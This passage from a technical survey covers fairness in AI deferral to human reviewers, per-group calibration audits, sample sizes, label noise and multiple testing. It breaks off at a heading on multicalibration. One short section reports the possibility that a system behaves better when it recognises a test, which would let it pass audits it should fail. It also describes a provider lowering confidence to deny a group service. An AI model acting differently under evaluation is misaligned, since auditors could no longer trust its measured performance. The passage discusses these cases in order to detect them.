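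In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, Konuk, Welch and colleagues applied the same sum to a whole population, using real assessments by 66 doctors. The task was to classify ovarian tumours in ultrasound images from 3,652 patients, and about 14 doctors assessed each examination. Like the model, the doctors made more errors where the model was less certain, but they made fewer than the model in the least certain cases. Deferral therefore improved results up to a point, then made them worse. A risk-coverage curve doesn't show this because it leaves out the deferred cases, which makes deferring everything appear best.

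The best answer rate was 60% with one uncertainty method and 95% with another. The system needed more help from doctors on images from hospitals or devices absent from the training data. Konuk and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen on familiar data may not suit such settings, so using one threshold for all hospitals could leave some with too few reviews.

### The burden of being deferred

A group's final error rate does not measure the burden of review on the people in it. Suppose a bank decides most loan applications immediately but needs 14 days for a review. If it defers 10% of applications from one group and 40% from another, the average wait is 1.4 days in the first group and 5.6 in the second, even if both groups end up with the same error rate. Reviewers may also ask for more documents or look harder for faults. An operator could impose this burden on purpose by lowering a group's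 confidence scores.

One way to include the burden on the person is to measure it in errors, as $w$ per review, and add $w(1-a_g)$ to the group's error. In the first example, deferral lowered the error from 20% to 12%. If a review is as bad for the person as a fifth of an error ($w = 0.2$), deferring 40% of cases adds 8 points, which cancels the gain. In medicine, $w$ may be negative for some patients, because a deferred patient gets a doctor's attention.

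*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) warns that deferral patterns in a lending system could also expose private information by revealing applicants' demographic attributes. The method it proposes has no fairness constraint.

### Equal deferral rates and unequal errors

When groups have equal deferral rates, they share the waiting equally, but their remaining errors may still differ. *Knowing When to Defer* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) shows this in school mathematics. It tested three models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly, so that the least certain predictions can be passed to a teacher. The test data covered 1,493 students on Eedi, an online learning platform, whom the models had not seen in training.

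Deferring the 20% of predictions with the highest uncertainty, as measured by Monte Carlo dropout, raised accuracy among the rest by 2.3 to 3.0 points, from about 72%. The deferred predictions were wrong 1.45 to 1.60 times as often as those kept, so the uncertainty score helped identify errors. Still, about a quarter of the kept predictions were wrong.

| Students | Share of predictions deferred, across the three models |
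|---|---|
| Female, male and unspecified gender | 19–22% |
| Four levels of ability | 16–23% |
| School Years 5–8 | 15–18% |
| School Years 9–11 | 22–29% |

Mitton and colleagues call the deferral fair across ability levels and find that it treats the gender groups equivalently. They attribute the rise with school year to harder mathematics and do not consider it unfair. But these rates give only $a_g$ in the identity. Suppose a system defers 20% of cases in each of two groups, and teachers err on 10% of those. If the model errs on 15% of the cases it answers in one group and 35% in the other, the final error rates are 14% and 30%. The study does not report the remaining error by gender or school year, and no teachers took part, so it cannot show that the groups end up with similar error rates.

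The higher deferral rate for older students could even help them, if the models make more mistakes in those years and teachers can correct those mistakes. The students with the lowest ability had the lowest deferral rate, 16–17%. Mitton and colleagues find this reassuring because it means the system does not hand weak students to a teacher by default. But they also found that the models often predict failure with high confidence on hard questions. If the models do the same for weak students, teachers would rarely see those predictions when they are wrong.

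The deferral gap, the difference in deferral rates between groups, has the same limitation. *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tasar proposed it in 2025 as a measure of fair outcomes, but tested it with random answers in place of a human reviewer. The test therefore could not show how deferral affects accuracy when a person decides.

### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold selects cases for deferral based only on how likely the model is to be wrong. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being wrong on each of two cases, while a reviewer has a 10% chance of being wrong on the first and a 40% chance on the second. The threshold would defer both cases or neither, although only the first should go to the reviewer.

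Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed a solution they named learning to defer. The developer trains the model and its deferral rule together, to minimise the loss of the whole system:

$$\sum_i \Bigl[(1-d_i)\,\ell(y_i, \hat y_i) + d_i\bigl(\ell(y_i, h_i) + c\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $d_i$ is 1 if the system defers case $i$ and 0 if it answers, $\hat y_i$ is the model's prediction, $h_i$ is the person's decision, $y_i$ is the correct answer, $\ell$ is the loss from a decision, and $c$ is the penalty for a review, apart from any mistakes. The best rule is to defer when the model's expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus $c$. If the person's loss were the same for every case, every deferred case would add the same amount, and the method would reduce to Chow's rule with a single penalty for review.

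Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. A confidence threshold would send these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Similarly, if a reviewer is biased against a group, a less biased model should defer fewer of that group's cases.

They tested this on records of criminal defendants and of patients, using a second classifier in place of a human decision-maker. For defendants, the task was to predict reoffending. The second classifier's inputs also included whether the person had reoffended violently, which partly reveals the answer. It was wrong 24% of the time, compared with 29% for an ordinary model without that information.

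One test made the simulated person unreliable for defendants below the average age by reversing its decisions on them with a probability of 30%. The system that learned to defer sent the simulated person fewer of these defendants and more of the older ones than a system with a fixed penalty for review did. It was also more accurate at every deferral rate, and its best versions outperformed both the simulated person and the ordinary model. These gains did not leave the worst-served of four subgroups, defined by race and age, worse off.

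The results show that the method can adapt to a reviewer whose errors follow a stable pattern. To use it with real reviewers, a developer needs their decisions on cases with known answers from every group, and a small group may have too few such cases. Sending fewer of a group's cases to a biased reviewer can also lower the group's error, but the bias still affects every case from that group that the reviewer sees.

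### How deferral changes the reviewer's accuracy

Past decisions may also be a poor guide, because people can perform differently once a model chooses their cases. Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) by asking 198 people whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs that a model had deferred, and the information they saw about the model varied between photographs. People were more accurate when they were told that the model had deferred the photograph, and less accurate when they saw its prediction. The predictions gave no useful guidance, because the researchers had chosen photographs on which the model was wrong half the time.

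*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Banovic, 2025) found that hiding predictions likely to be wrong prevented part of the harm that inaccurate AI does to clinicians' accuracy. But when clinicians were told that the AI had abstained, they undertreated more patients, especially if they had not used AI in their practice before. A group with many deferred cases would be more exposed to this undertreatment.

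The mix of deferred cases matters too. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, first showed that deferral can change this mix. They tested three deferral methods on a set of chest X-rays in which 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. One method used confidence alone, and the other two also took human accuracy into account. With a target of deferring 10% of all images, the methods deferred 38%, 46% and 48% of the images with a collapsed lung.

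This can be the right choice if the model is bad at recognising a rare condition, but it can also fill the reviewers' queue with one kind of case. In a second test, the researchers removed training images of one class of galaxy. That class's share of the deferred images then rose from about half to about 90% with two of the methods, and from 46% to 67% with the third.

To measure the effect on people, researchers gave 226 online participants 150 deferred images each and asked whether each galaxy was smooth. Each participant's queue contained mostly smooth galaxies, mostly non-smooth ones or an equal mix. All three types of queue drew on the same two pools of 135 images, and participants weren't told whether their answers were right. The table gives the share of correct answers. The two approximate figures were calculated from the average accuracy for the whole queue.

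| Queue | Smooth galaxies | Non-smooth galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Equal mix | 0.72 | about 0.78 |
| 90% non-smooth | 0.79 | about 0.65 |

Participants did worse on whichever class dominated their queue. Their average accuracy was 0.75 with the equal mix and 0.65 or 0.66 with the unbalanced mixes, because most images in those queues came from the class that people judged badly. For smooth galaxies, the human error term in the identity rises from 28% to 38%. If 40% of a group's cases were deferred, a 10-point increase in human error would add 4 percentage points to the group's final error.

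Participants did best on the rare class, which was surprising because earlier research on airport screening and mammography found that people tend to miss rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expect a more even mix and start to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. In the unbalanced queues, participants who changed their answer after a longer run were more often wrong. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so their explanation is tentative. They propose telling reviewers that their queue may be unbalanced.

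The groups in this study are image classes, not groups of people. A demographic group might suffer the same effect if most of its deferred cases had the same correct answer, but the study did not test this.

### Prediction sets as advice to people

Some systems give the reviewer a prediction set along with the case. These sets can be calibrated separately for each group so that they contain the correct answer equally often in every group. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found that this made the benefit to people's decisions less equal across groups.

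Researchers recruited 600 people for three preregistered experiments. Participants identified occupations from photographs or biographies, or emotions from voice recordings. In each experiment, a quarter of the participants received no help, and the rest saw sets of possible answers produced by pooled calibration, separate calibration or an average-size method. The last method fixes the average number of answers per set across all cases but has no conformal guarantee.

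Cresswell and colleagues estimated how much the sets raised each group's odds of a correct answer, allowing for the difficulty of each case. The disparity ratio is the largest of these improvements divided by the smallest, so a ratio of 1 means the sets helped all groups equally. In the table, the coverage gap is in percentage points, and the size gap is the largest difference in average set size between groups.

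| Task and groups | Method | Coverage gap | Size gap | Disparity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, four age categories | Pooled | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| | Separate | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| | Average size | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Biographies, women and men | Pooled | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| | Separate | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| | Average size | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| Voices, women and men | Pooled | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
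| | Separate | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| | Average size | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |

This is probably because people benefit more from small sets. If a model is less accurate for one group, equalising coverage requires larger sets for that group and allows smaller ones for the others. The group for which the model is already more accurate then gets the most useful advice. With separately calibrated sets, the odds of a correct answer rose by 37% for photographs of younger people and fell by 9% for photographs of older people, although the fall was not statistically significant.

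Cresswell and colleagues recommend equal set sizes instead, because differences in set size tracked the disparities across their experiments while differences in coverage did not. However, they did not test a method designed to equalise set sizes between groups. The biographies are also a clear exception in the table, where the average-size method had almost no size gap but the highest disparity ratio of the three methods. Equal set sizes therefore do not guarantee equal benefit. The ratio also compares improvements, so a method that helps every group equally leaves any earlier gap in accuracy in place.

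The follow-up by Liu and colleagues, who include two of the original researchers, supports the recommendation. They replaced the human participants with language models so they could compare five ways of building the sets on four tasks. Separate calibration again gave less equal benefits than pooled calibration on all three original tasks, but the effects differed in size from those in people. For the voices, the disparity ratio rose from 1.11 to 1.79 with a language model and from 1.01 to 1.28 with people. For the biographies, it barely changed with a language model, from 1.07 to 1.08.

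In every task, disparities tended to be smaller for methods with smaller size gaps but larger for methods with smaller coverage gaps. Each trend is based on only five methods. Liu and colleagues favour calibrating by clusters of similar answers, regardless of a person's group, because this usually produced both useful sets and fairly equal benefits.

Average set size can also mislead. *Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a group can have smaller sets on average but larger ones within every category of case. Suppose sets average 2.2 answers for women and 2.0 for men in an occupation that is easy to predict, and 6.5 for women and 6.0 for men in one that is difficult. If 80% of the women but only 20% of the men work in the easy occupation, the overall averages are 3.1 for women and 5.2 for men. Enlarging the women's sets to equalise those averages would worsen their disadvantage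 within each occupation.

Whether to prioritize coverage or set size depends on how the system uses the sets. In these experiments, a mistake counted the same whether or not it happened because the set left out the correct answer, and participants could choose an answer outside the set. Low coverage would matter much more if a hospital ruled out every diagnosis outside the set, as it would for the high-risk groups in the Alzheimer's audit.

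### Deferral and fairness in medical images

*People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) presents PecMan, a system designed to improve accuracy and fairness together while limiting clinicians' workload. PecMan trains one classifier for each patient group on top of a shared network. For each image, another network chooses one or more classifiers, a clinician, or both, and a final step merges their answers. The training loss gives more weight to difficult cases and to groups whose losses differ most from those of the whole population. The system needs group labels only during training.

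PecMan was tested on skin photographs, mammograms and two collections of chest X-rays, with two groups in each dataset, defined by sex, age or race. The main fairness measure was AUROC for the diagnosis, lowered when results differed between the groups and averaged over all answer rates. PecMan scored 1.1 to 1.6 points higher than the best competing method on each dataset. It scored 1.1 to 3.6 points higher than one of the competitors, a version of learning to defer with a fairness penalty.

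On the skin photographs, with half of the cases reserved for clinicians, about 30% of the system's choices between the two classifiers went to the one trained on the sex opposite the patient's. This did little harm because each classifier also worked reasonably well for the other sex. Part of the system's advantage also comes from combining the classifiers' answers with the clinician's, which it can do even when a clinician sees every case.

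Zhang and colleagues simulated the clinicians, setting their accuracy at 95% or 98% on three of the datasets. For the mammograms, the simulated accuracy was 92% for patients aged 55 or under and 98% for older patients. Within each group, the simulated errors were random, regardless of how difficult the image was. The real doctors in the ultrasound study made more errors on the cases where the model was uncertain, so the simulation may overstate how much deferral would help.

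## Measuring uncertainty group by group, and how much data it takes

An auditor can look for the failures described above by repeating the usual measurements within each group. The auditor needs test cases with known answers, the model's score for each case, and the reviewers' decisions on the deferred cases. The arithmetic is simple, but small groups rarely have enough cases for a firm answer.

### The steps of an audit

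Before looking at any results, the auditor fixes the groups, the confidence threshold and the highest acceptable error rate in a group. Choosing groups after seeing the results would nearly always let an auditor find one that did badly by chance, and could let a provider leave out one that did badly for a real reason. A threshold tuned on the test cases will also look better on those cases than on new ones.

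The auditor then runs the model on the test cases and reports six figures for each group, using the same threshold for all.

| Figure for each group | Problem it can reveal | Problem it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of test cases | Too little data to judge the group | Any fault in the model |
| Signed calibration gap | Scores too high or too low on average | Opposite errors that cancel, at different scores or in smaller groups inside this one |
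| Error AUROC | Uncertainty that does not rank the group's errors | Scores that are all too high, or a badly placed threshold |
| Selective error | Too many mistakes among the answered cases | Mistakes by reviewers, or a group that rarely gets an answer |
| Answer rate | A heavy burden of deferral | Whether the answers are right |
| Final error after deferral | Too many mistakes by model and reviewers together | Delay and other burdens of review |

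Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026), in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, report part of such an audit. Their model estimates a patient's risk of dying within 30 days of entering intensive care. Across 9,806 test patients, the average predicted risk was 0.1 percentage points below the actual death rate. But the average prediction was 2.4 points too high for the 895 Black patients and 3.0 points too low for the 1,826 patients of other or unknown race. The researchers flagged any group with a calibration gap above 2 points, or with an AUROC for predicting death more than 0.03 below the overall figure, which came to five of 18 groups.

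Their rule ignores group size, and they give no intervals for the calibration gaps, but the death rates and group sizes are enough for rough estimates. For Black patients, the 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 4.2 points too high, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. For the 272 Asian patients, the predicted risk was 1.8 points too low, which did not trigger a flag, but the interval runs from 5.7 points too low to 2.1 too high. The gap for this group could therefore be larger than for either of the flagged racial groups.

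The study also shows that a signed gap can miss overestimates and underestimates that cancel out. When the researchers applied their models to patients at other hospitals, small average gaps hid overestimates of up to 16.7 points among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk.

The decision about each group should rest on the interval as well as the estimate. Suppose the limit on selective error is 5%, and the model answers 180 of a group's 300 test cases and gets 9 wrong. The observed rate is 5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 9%. The operator can deploy the system for a group if the upper end of the interval is below the limit and the final error is acceptable. Otherwise, the operator can defer the whole group to reviewers if they do well on its cases and the system can recognise its members before answering. The system can't recognise them in advance if the group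 is defined by the correct diagnosis. If neither option works, the operator should withhold the system until there is more data or a better model.

### Why small groups look miscalibrated

The table leaves out ECE because that measure makes small groups look worse calibrated than they are. ECE averages the absolute gap in each bin, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling, and even a perfectly calibrated score has a positive ECE in a finite sample.

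A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose every prediction has a confidence of $a$ and really is right with probability $a$. The auditor divides $n$ cases into $M$ equal bins of $n/M$ cases each. By chance, the accuracy in a bin varies around $a$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{a(1-a)M/n}$. If this variation is roughly normal, its average absolute size is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. Every bin has the same expected gap, so

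$$E[\text{ECE}] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2M\,a(1-a)}{\pi n}}$$

The table applies this with an accuracy of 0.9 and 15 bins. The last column shows how far the signed gap would typically be from zero.

| Cases in the group | Expected ECE | 95% range of the signed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0.10 | −0.065 to 0.065 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | −0.019 to 0.019 |
| 18,217 | 0.007 | −0.004 to 0.004 |

The group of 83 has an ECE 15 times that of the group of 18,217, although the scores are perfectly calibrated in both. The signed gap is also less precise in the small group, but it averages zero in both.

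The formula is only a guide, because with 83 cases each bin holds five or six, too few for the normal approximation. Exact counting gives an expected ECE of 0.11. Real scores also vary between cases, which makes the bias smaller at the same average accuracy, because results are more predictable when confidence is close to 1.

The formula also assumes that there is no real miscalibration. If a bin's true gap is large, chance makes it look smaller about as often as larger, and most of the bias disappears. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) reports that estimated ECE falls steadily as the data grow, and that the bias is worst for well-calibrated models. An auditor therefore cannot correct every group's estimate by subtracting the formula's value.

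*The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured the effect of sample size on a badly calibrated model, DeepSeek-8B, using repeated samples from 771 test items on gender bias. Average ECE fell only from 0.263 with 50 items to 0.240 with 500. But ECE varied widely across samples of 50, with a standard deviation of 0.038, so two groups of that size could easily differ by 0.05 by chance. The standard deviation for samples of 500 was 0.008, partly because those samples shared most of their items.

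Equal group sizes do not make the comparison fair either. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* shows that the bias shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%, for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. By the formula above, a perfectly calibrated group of 500 would have an expected ECE of 0.04 at 90% accuracy and 0.06 at 70%, so the less accurate group would also look less well calibrated.

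Using fewer bins reduces this bias but lets more real errors cancel within each bin, which makes ECE too low. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives the number of bins that minimises the combined effect.

Another approach is to subtract the part of each squared gap that chance would explain:

$$\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}(B_m)\bigl(1-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)}{|B_m|-1}$$

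In a bin of 20 cases with a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, the squared gap is 0.0100. Subtracting the correction of 0.0084 leaves 0.0016, equivalent to a gap of 4 percentage points instead of 10. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that tests based on the uncorrected estimate reject well-calibrated models too often. Corrected estimates can be slightly negative when a model is well calibrated.

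No correction is best in every case. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) compared seven estimators on simulated models with perfect calibration. A corrected estimator with equal-sized bins had the second-lowest bias, behind one that performed badly under realistic miscalibration. The choice among the remaining estimators depends on how miscalibrated the auditor expects the model to be.

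Medical researchers often use a related measure, the ICI, which replaces the bins with a smooth curve. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) warns that differences in ICI between groups reflect sample size as well as real miscalibration. In one published comparison, the largest racial or ethnic group was more than ten times the size of the smallest. Sample size also affects ECE, so *meval* (2025), which presents software for auditing groups, calls it unsuitable for comparing them.

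### A deepfake audit whose gaps disappeared

A bug in the software that calculates ECE can also create differences between groups. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, June 2026) corrects an earlier version of the paper, which had reported that a deepfake detector was significantly less well calibrated for some groups, defined by gender, age and skin appearance.

Biswas had recalibrated the detector with isotonic regression, which gives many images the same score. To form equal-sized bins, the software sorted the images by score and left ties in their original order. Where the file listed real and fake images separately, most bins of tied scores contained only real or only fake images.

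In one case, the recalibrated detector gave every image an 83.8% chance of being fake, and 83.0% of the images were fake, so the correct calibration error is 0.008. But the software calculated a gap of 0.162 in a bin containing only fakes and 0.838 in a bin containing only real images, and it reported an overall error of 0.268.

Biswas fixed the fault by ordering tied images at random. Every group's ECE fell to between a quarter and a half of its earlier value, and the significant gaps disappeared. The table shows how far the worst group's ECE exceeded the ECE for all images.

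| Attribute | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.012 | −0.006 to 0.019 |
| Age | 0.045 | −0.018 to 0.062 |
| Ethnicity | 0.030 | −0.096 to 0.053 |
| Skin appearance | 0.011 | −0.015 to 0.018 |

These results do not show that the detector is equally well calibrated for everyone. The interval for age includes zero, but it also includes a gap of 6 points. Biswas concludes that the test had too little data to detect gaps of the size that remained. To show that groups are close to equal, an auditor has to set the largest acceptable gap in advance and check that the whole interval lies within it. With a limit of 2 points, age and ethnicity would fail. Gender would pass on the measure in the table but fail in a direct comparison of men and women, where the interval runs from −3.9 to 0.2 points.

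The intervals are wide because the 11,190 test images show only 70 people. Images of one person resemble each other, so the hundredth adds much less information than the first image of somebody new. If there are $m$ images per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for the same person, the effective number of independent cases is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 160 images per person, the 11,190 images would be equivalent to about 660 independent ones at a correlation of 0.1, and about 140 at a correlation of 0.5. Biswas allowed for this by resampling people instead of single images when calculating the intervals. The same problem arises with repeated hospital visits or several questions about one text. The intensive-care audit avoided it by including only one stay per patient.

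### How many cases a guarantee needs

An audit of the whole population can approve a system that fails one group badly. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, October 2026) calculates how often this would happen. The audit tests 400 cases to certify that a system fails less than 5% of the time. A system passes if it fails at most 11 cases, so one with a true failure rate of 5% or more has at most a 2.5% chance of passing.

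Suppose a system fails on 15% of a group that makes up 1% of cases, and on 2% of all other cases. Its overall failure rate is 2.13%, and it passes the 400-case audit with a probability of 0.849. On average, only four of those cases come from the group. A larger audit of the same kind makes the problem worse. With 1,600 cases, the system is almost certain to pass because its overall failure rate is below 5%.

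To certify the group itself, the auditor needs 312 of its cases. With that many, a group with a true failure rate of 2% has an 80% chance of passing. If the group makes up 1% of the population and the auditor samples from the whole population, finding 312 of its cases takes 312/0.01, or 31,200, cases in all. The table gives the results for larger groups with the same failure rates.

| Group's share of cases | Overall failure rate | Chance that the 400-case audit passes the system | Total cases needed to certify the group |
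|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.13% | 85% | 31,200 |
| 5% | 2.65% | 63% | 6,240 |
| 10% | 3.30% | 33% | 3,120 |
| 20% | 4.60% | 4% | 1,560 |

A sample can be too small to certify a group even if the model makes no mistakes on it. If the true failure rate is 5%, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ cases is $0.95^n$, which first drops below 2.5% at 72 cases. A 400-case audit has about 40 cases from a group that makes up 10% of cases, which is too few to certify that group whatever the results.

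These figures follow from the assumed failure rates and independent cases, not from any particular AI system. If records show who belongs to the group, an auditor can search the 31,200 cases and label only the 312 from the group. Deferral increases the number of cases needed, because only answered cases count towards selective error. If the model answers 60% of the group's cases, the auditor needs about 52,000 cases in all.

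Certifying several groups also takes more data. To keep the chance of wrongly certifying any of ten groups below 2.5%, the auditor can limit the chance of error in each group's test to 0.25%, which raises the minimum for each group from 72 cases without a failure to 117. If the operator deploys only when all ten groups pass, this adjustment is unnecessary, but good systems will often fail. A system that is acceptable in every group and has an 80% chance of passing each test would pass all ten independent tests only 11% of the time.

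### Detectable differences and multiple tests

Many audits test for differences between groups instead of certifying each one. The auditor should then report the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that the test would find with a given probability, usually 80%. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, published in July, use the formula

$$\text{MDE} = (1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

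where $p$ is the rate they compare and $n$ is the number of relevant cases in the smallest group. The two constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection.

They simulated patients for 16 disease-prediction tasks and compared error rates across 15 attributes, such as income, race and age. They calculated two gaps between groups, one in the share of ill people the model identifies and one in the share of healthy people it wrongly flags, and used the larger as their measure. For $n$, they counted only the ill patients in the smallest group, because only those patients affect the first share.

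The smallest age group averaged 30 ill patients, so the minimum detectable effect was 33 points. The observed gap averaged 11.3 points and was not statistically significant for any disease. Roy and colleagues stress that this does not rule out a real gap, because the test had little chance of detecting one of that size. When patients were grouped by both race and insurance, the smallest group averaged only three ill patients. The formula then gives a minimum detectable effect of 102 points, which is more than the largest possible difference.

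The observed gap was below the minimum detectable effect for 12 of the 15 attributes. Ten of those 12 still showed significant gaps for at least 11 diseases, probably in part because the significance tests pooled three simulated cohorts. The formula therefore helps judge how informative a negative result is, but it doesn't strictly limit what a test can detect. It also applies to selective error. With an error rate of around 10%, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two groups takes about 565 answered cases per group, and detecting 10 points takes about 140.

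The choice of test determines who bears the risk when data are scarce. A test for differences assumes that groups are equal until the data show otherwise, so it usually finds no problem in a small group. Certification requires evidence that the model is not failing a group, which a small group usually has too little data to provide. Certification is therefore safer for deciding whether a model can answer without a person, because a person answers when data are lacking.

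Testing many groups also produces false alarms. An auditor who tests 18 independent groups at the 5% level has about a 60% chance of getting at least one significant result even if no real differences exist. The intensive-care audit covered 18 groups, many of them overlapping, and describes its results as exploratory because it did not adjust for multiple testing.

Roy and colleagues tested 240 combinations of disease and attribute. If there were no real differences, about 12 would still appear significant by chance at the 5% level. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $p$-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one no greater than its rank times 0.05/240. That result and all those before it count as significant, which limits the expected share of false alarms among them to 5%. The adjustment also makes real differences harder to detect, so the auditor should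 choose a short list of important groups in advance. Searching for groups that nobody listed requires other methods.

An audit's results apply only to the model version and population tested. Roy and colleagues also simulated continuous monitoring, with an alarm for growing differences between patients with different insurance. At their reference setting, the alarm detected 40 of 48 deteriorations, after an average delay of about 3,000 patients. Nearly all the missed deteriorations came from one simulated cohort and all the false alarms from another, so an alarm that works at one hospital may need different settings at another.

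### When labels are less reliable for some groups

More cases do not help if the answers used to judge the model are wrong. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and is right with probability $a$, and the label is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the model's errors. The auditor then measures an accuracy of

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = a - e(2a-1)$$

A perfectly calibrated model with 90% accuracy appears to be right 86% of the time if 5% of the labels are wrong, and 74% of the time if 20% are wrong. If one group's labels contain more errors, the model will look overconfident for that group even though its scores are correct.

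An audit can also miss a real problem if its labels share the model's bias. Roy and colleagues describe a widely used American program that predicted patients' health costs as a substitute for their health needs. At the same risk score, Black patients were sicker than white patients, because less had been spent on their care. An audit that used costs as the correct answer would have missed this.

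In *KAISEN*, Roy and colleagues tried to distinguish bad labels from a faulty model. They simulated uninsured patients with about 40% of their labels wrong, compared with 4% in the control setting. Their method correctly diagnosed all 144 controlled cases, including those with no added problem. However, no case combined both problems, and the researchers chose which patient data the method examined. When they had it examine unrelated data, it reported no material disparity in 36 of 48 cases with a faulty model and attributed the other 12 to bad labels.

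For some tasks, people disagree about the correct answer. Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Are you sure?*, studied 11 models that detect hate speech, using two collections of messages, SBIC and CREHate, labelled by people of known gender and ethnicity. Individual labels differed from the majority label 4.9% of the time in SBIC and 9.7% of the time in CREHate. These figures are not directly comparable, because each person has more influence on the majority in SBIC, which has only about three labels per message, than in CREHate, which has about 27.

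For each label, the researchers compared how well the model's probabilities matched the annotator's answer with how well they matched the majority's. They then measured how far each group's pattern departed from the pattern for all annotators, and interpreted a larger departure as greater uncertainty about that group's judgements. The departure was largest for either non-white men or non-white women with all 11 models on SBIC and with eight on CREHate. It was smallest for white men with nine models on SBIC, but smallest for non-white men with ten models on CREHate, so the results do not show a consistent disadvantage for all non-white annotators.

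Urbinati and colleagues found no significant relationship between this uncertainty and the models' accuracy scores, but they compared only 11 models, which is too few to detect any but a strong relationship. Their measure also tends to be larger for groups that supply few of the labels, because small samples vary more and large groups dominate the overall pattern. Part of the difference between groups may therefore reflect how many labels each group supplied.

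An auditor who uses only majority labels can still miss a group whose members judge messages differently. Reporting results separately for each group's labels would reveal the difference. Another option is to treat the share of people who chose an answer as the correct probability. If 70% of annotators call a message hateful and the model gives a probability of 0.7, the model matches their judgement exactly, but it looks underconfident against a majority label of "hateful". *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) simulated a model whose probabilities matched the annotators' shares perfectly. Testing it on 10,000 cases instead of 500 made the ordinary ECE estimate more precise but did not correct it, and it stayed at about 0.115.

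### Detecting deliberately lowered confidence

A provider could deliberately lower a model's confidence for one group and use the apparent uncertainty to deny that group service. The model could still give the right answers, so accuracy alone would not reveal this. A calibration check can reveal it because the model would be right much more often than its confidence implies, which gives the group a large negative signed calibration gap.

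The auditor also needs to know that the scores come from the provider's actual model. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, propose a check that keeps the model private. The provider first makes a cryptographic commitment to one model, so that it cannot swap in another later. It then runs that model on reference data with known answers and, for each case, supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the private information behind it. Further proofs show that the provider put each score in the right bin and that every bin's calibration gap is below a public limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

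The researchers tested the calibration check on five datasets by comparing an ordinary model with one whose confidence they lowered for a chosen group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, while ECE rose to between two and three times its original value. In the loan data, the group made up 2.2% of cases, and overall ECE rose from 0.9% to 2.9%. The gap in the affected bin was 11 points, which is why the method checks each bin instead of relying on the average.

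The check works only if the reference data include enough cases from the affected group. Detection became less reliable as the researchers removed those cases. If the auditor supplies the reference data, the provider cannot choose easy cases, but collecting new data costs more. A failed check does not prove intent, because ordinary miscalibration produces the same result. Rabanser and colleagues say a failed check should lead to further investigation.

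The proofs took less than a second per case for loan and income data, but an estimated 333 seconds per image for a model that predicts age from faces. At that speed, checking 312 images from one group would take about 29 hours.

A system may also behave better when it recognises a test. deVadoss calculates that a system with a true failure rate of 6% would pass the 400-case audit 0.2% of the time. If it recognised every test case and failed on them 60% less often, it would pass 74% of the time. deVadoss proposes drawing the test cases at random from real use, with the auditor committing to the selection in advance but keeping it secret until the system has answered. This requires someone independent who can establish the correct answers afterwards, without the system being able to tell which cases they are checking.

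## Checking and correcting many overlapping groups at once

An audit that checks one attribute at a time can miss errors in groups defined by a combination of attributes. Suppose a model makes predictions for 1,000 people, each with a confidence of 0.8, and there are 250 people in each combination of sex and age group. It is right for 70% of the younger women and older men, and for 90% of the younger men and older women. Its accuracy is therefore 80% for women, men, younger people and older people. All four checks show no gap, although the model's confidence is 10 points too high or too low in every combination of sex and age group.

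Checking every combination by hand soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,048 groups, because a group can require a yes, require a no or ignore each attribute, and every person belongs to 1,023 of them. Okoroafor (2026) points out in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* that recalibrating each group separately does not work either. An older woman, for example, would get one corrected score as a woman and another as an older person.

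### The multicalibration algorithm

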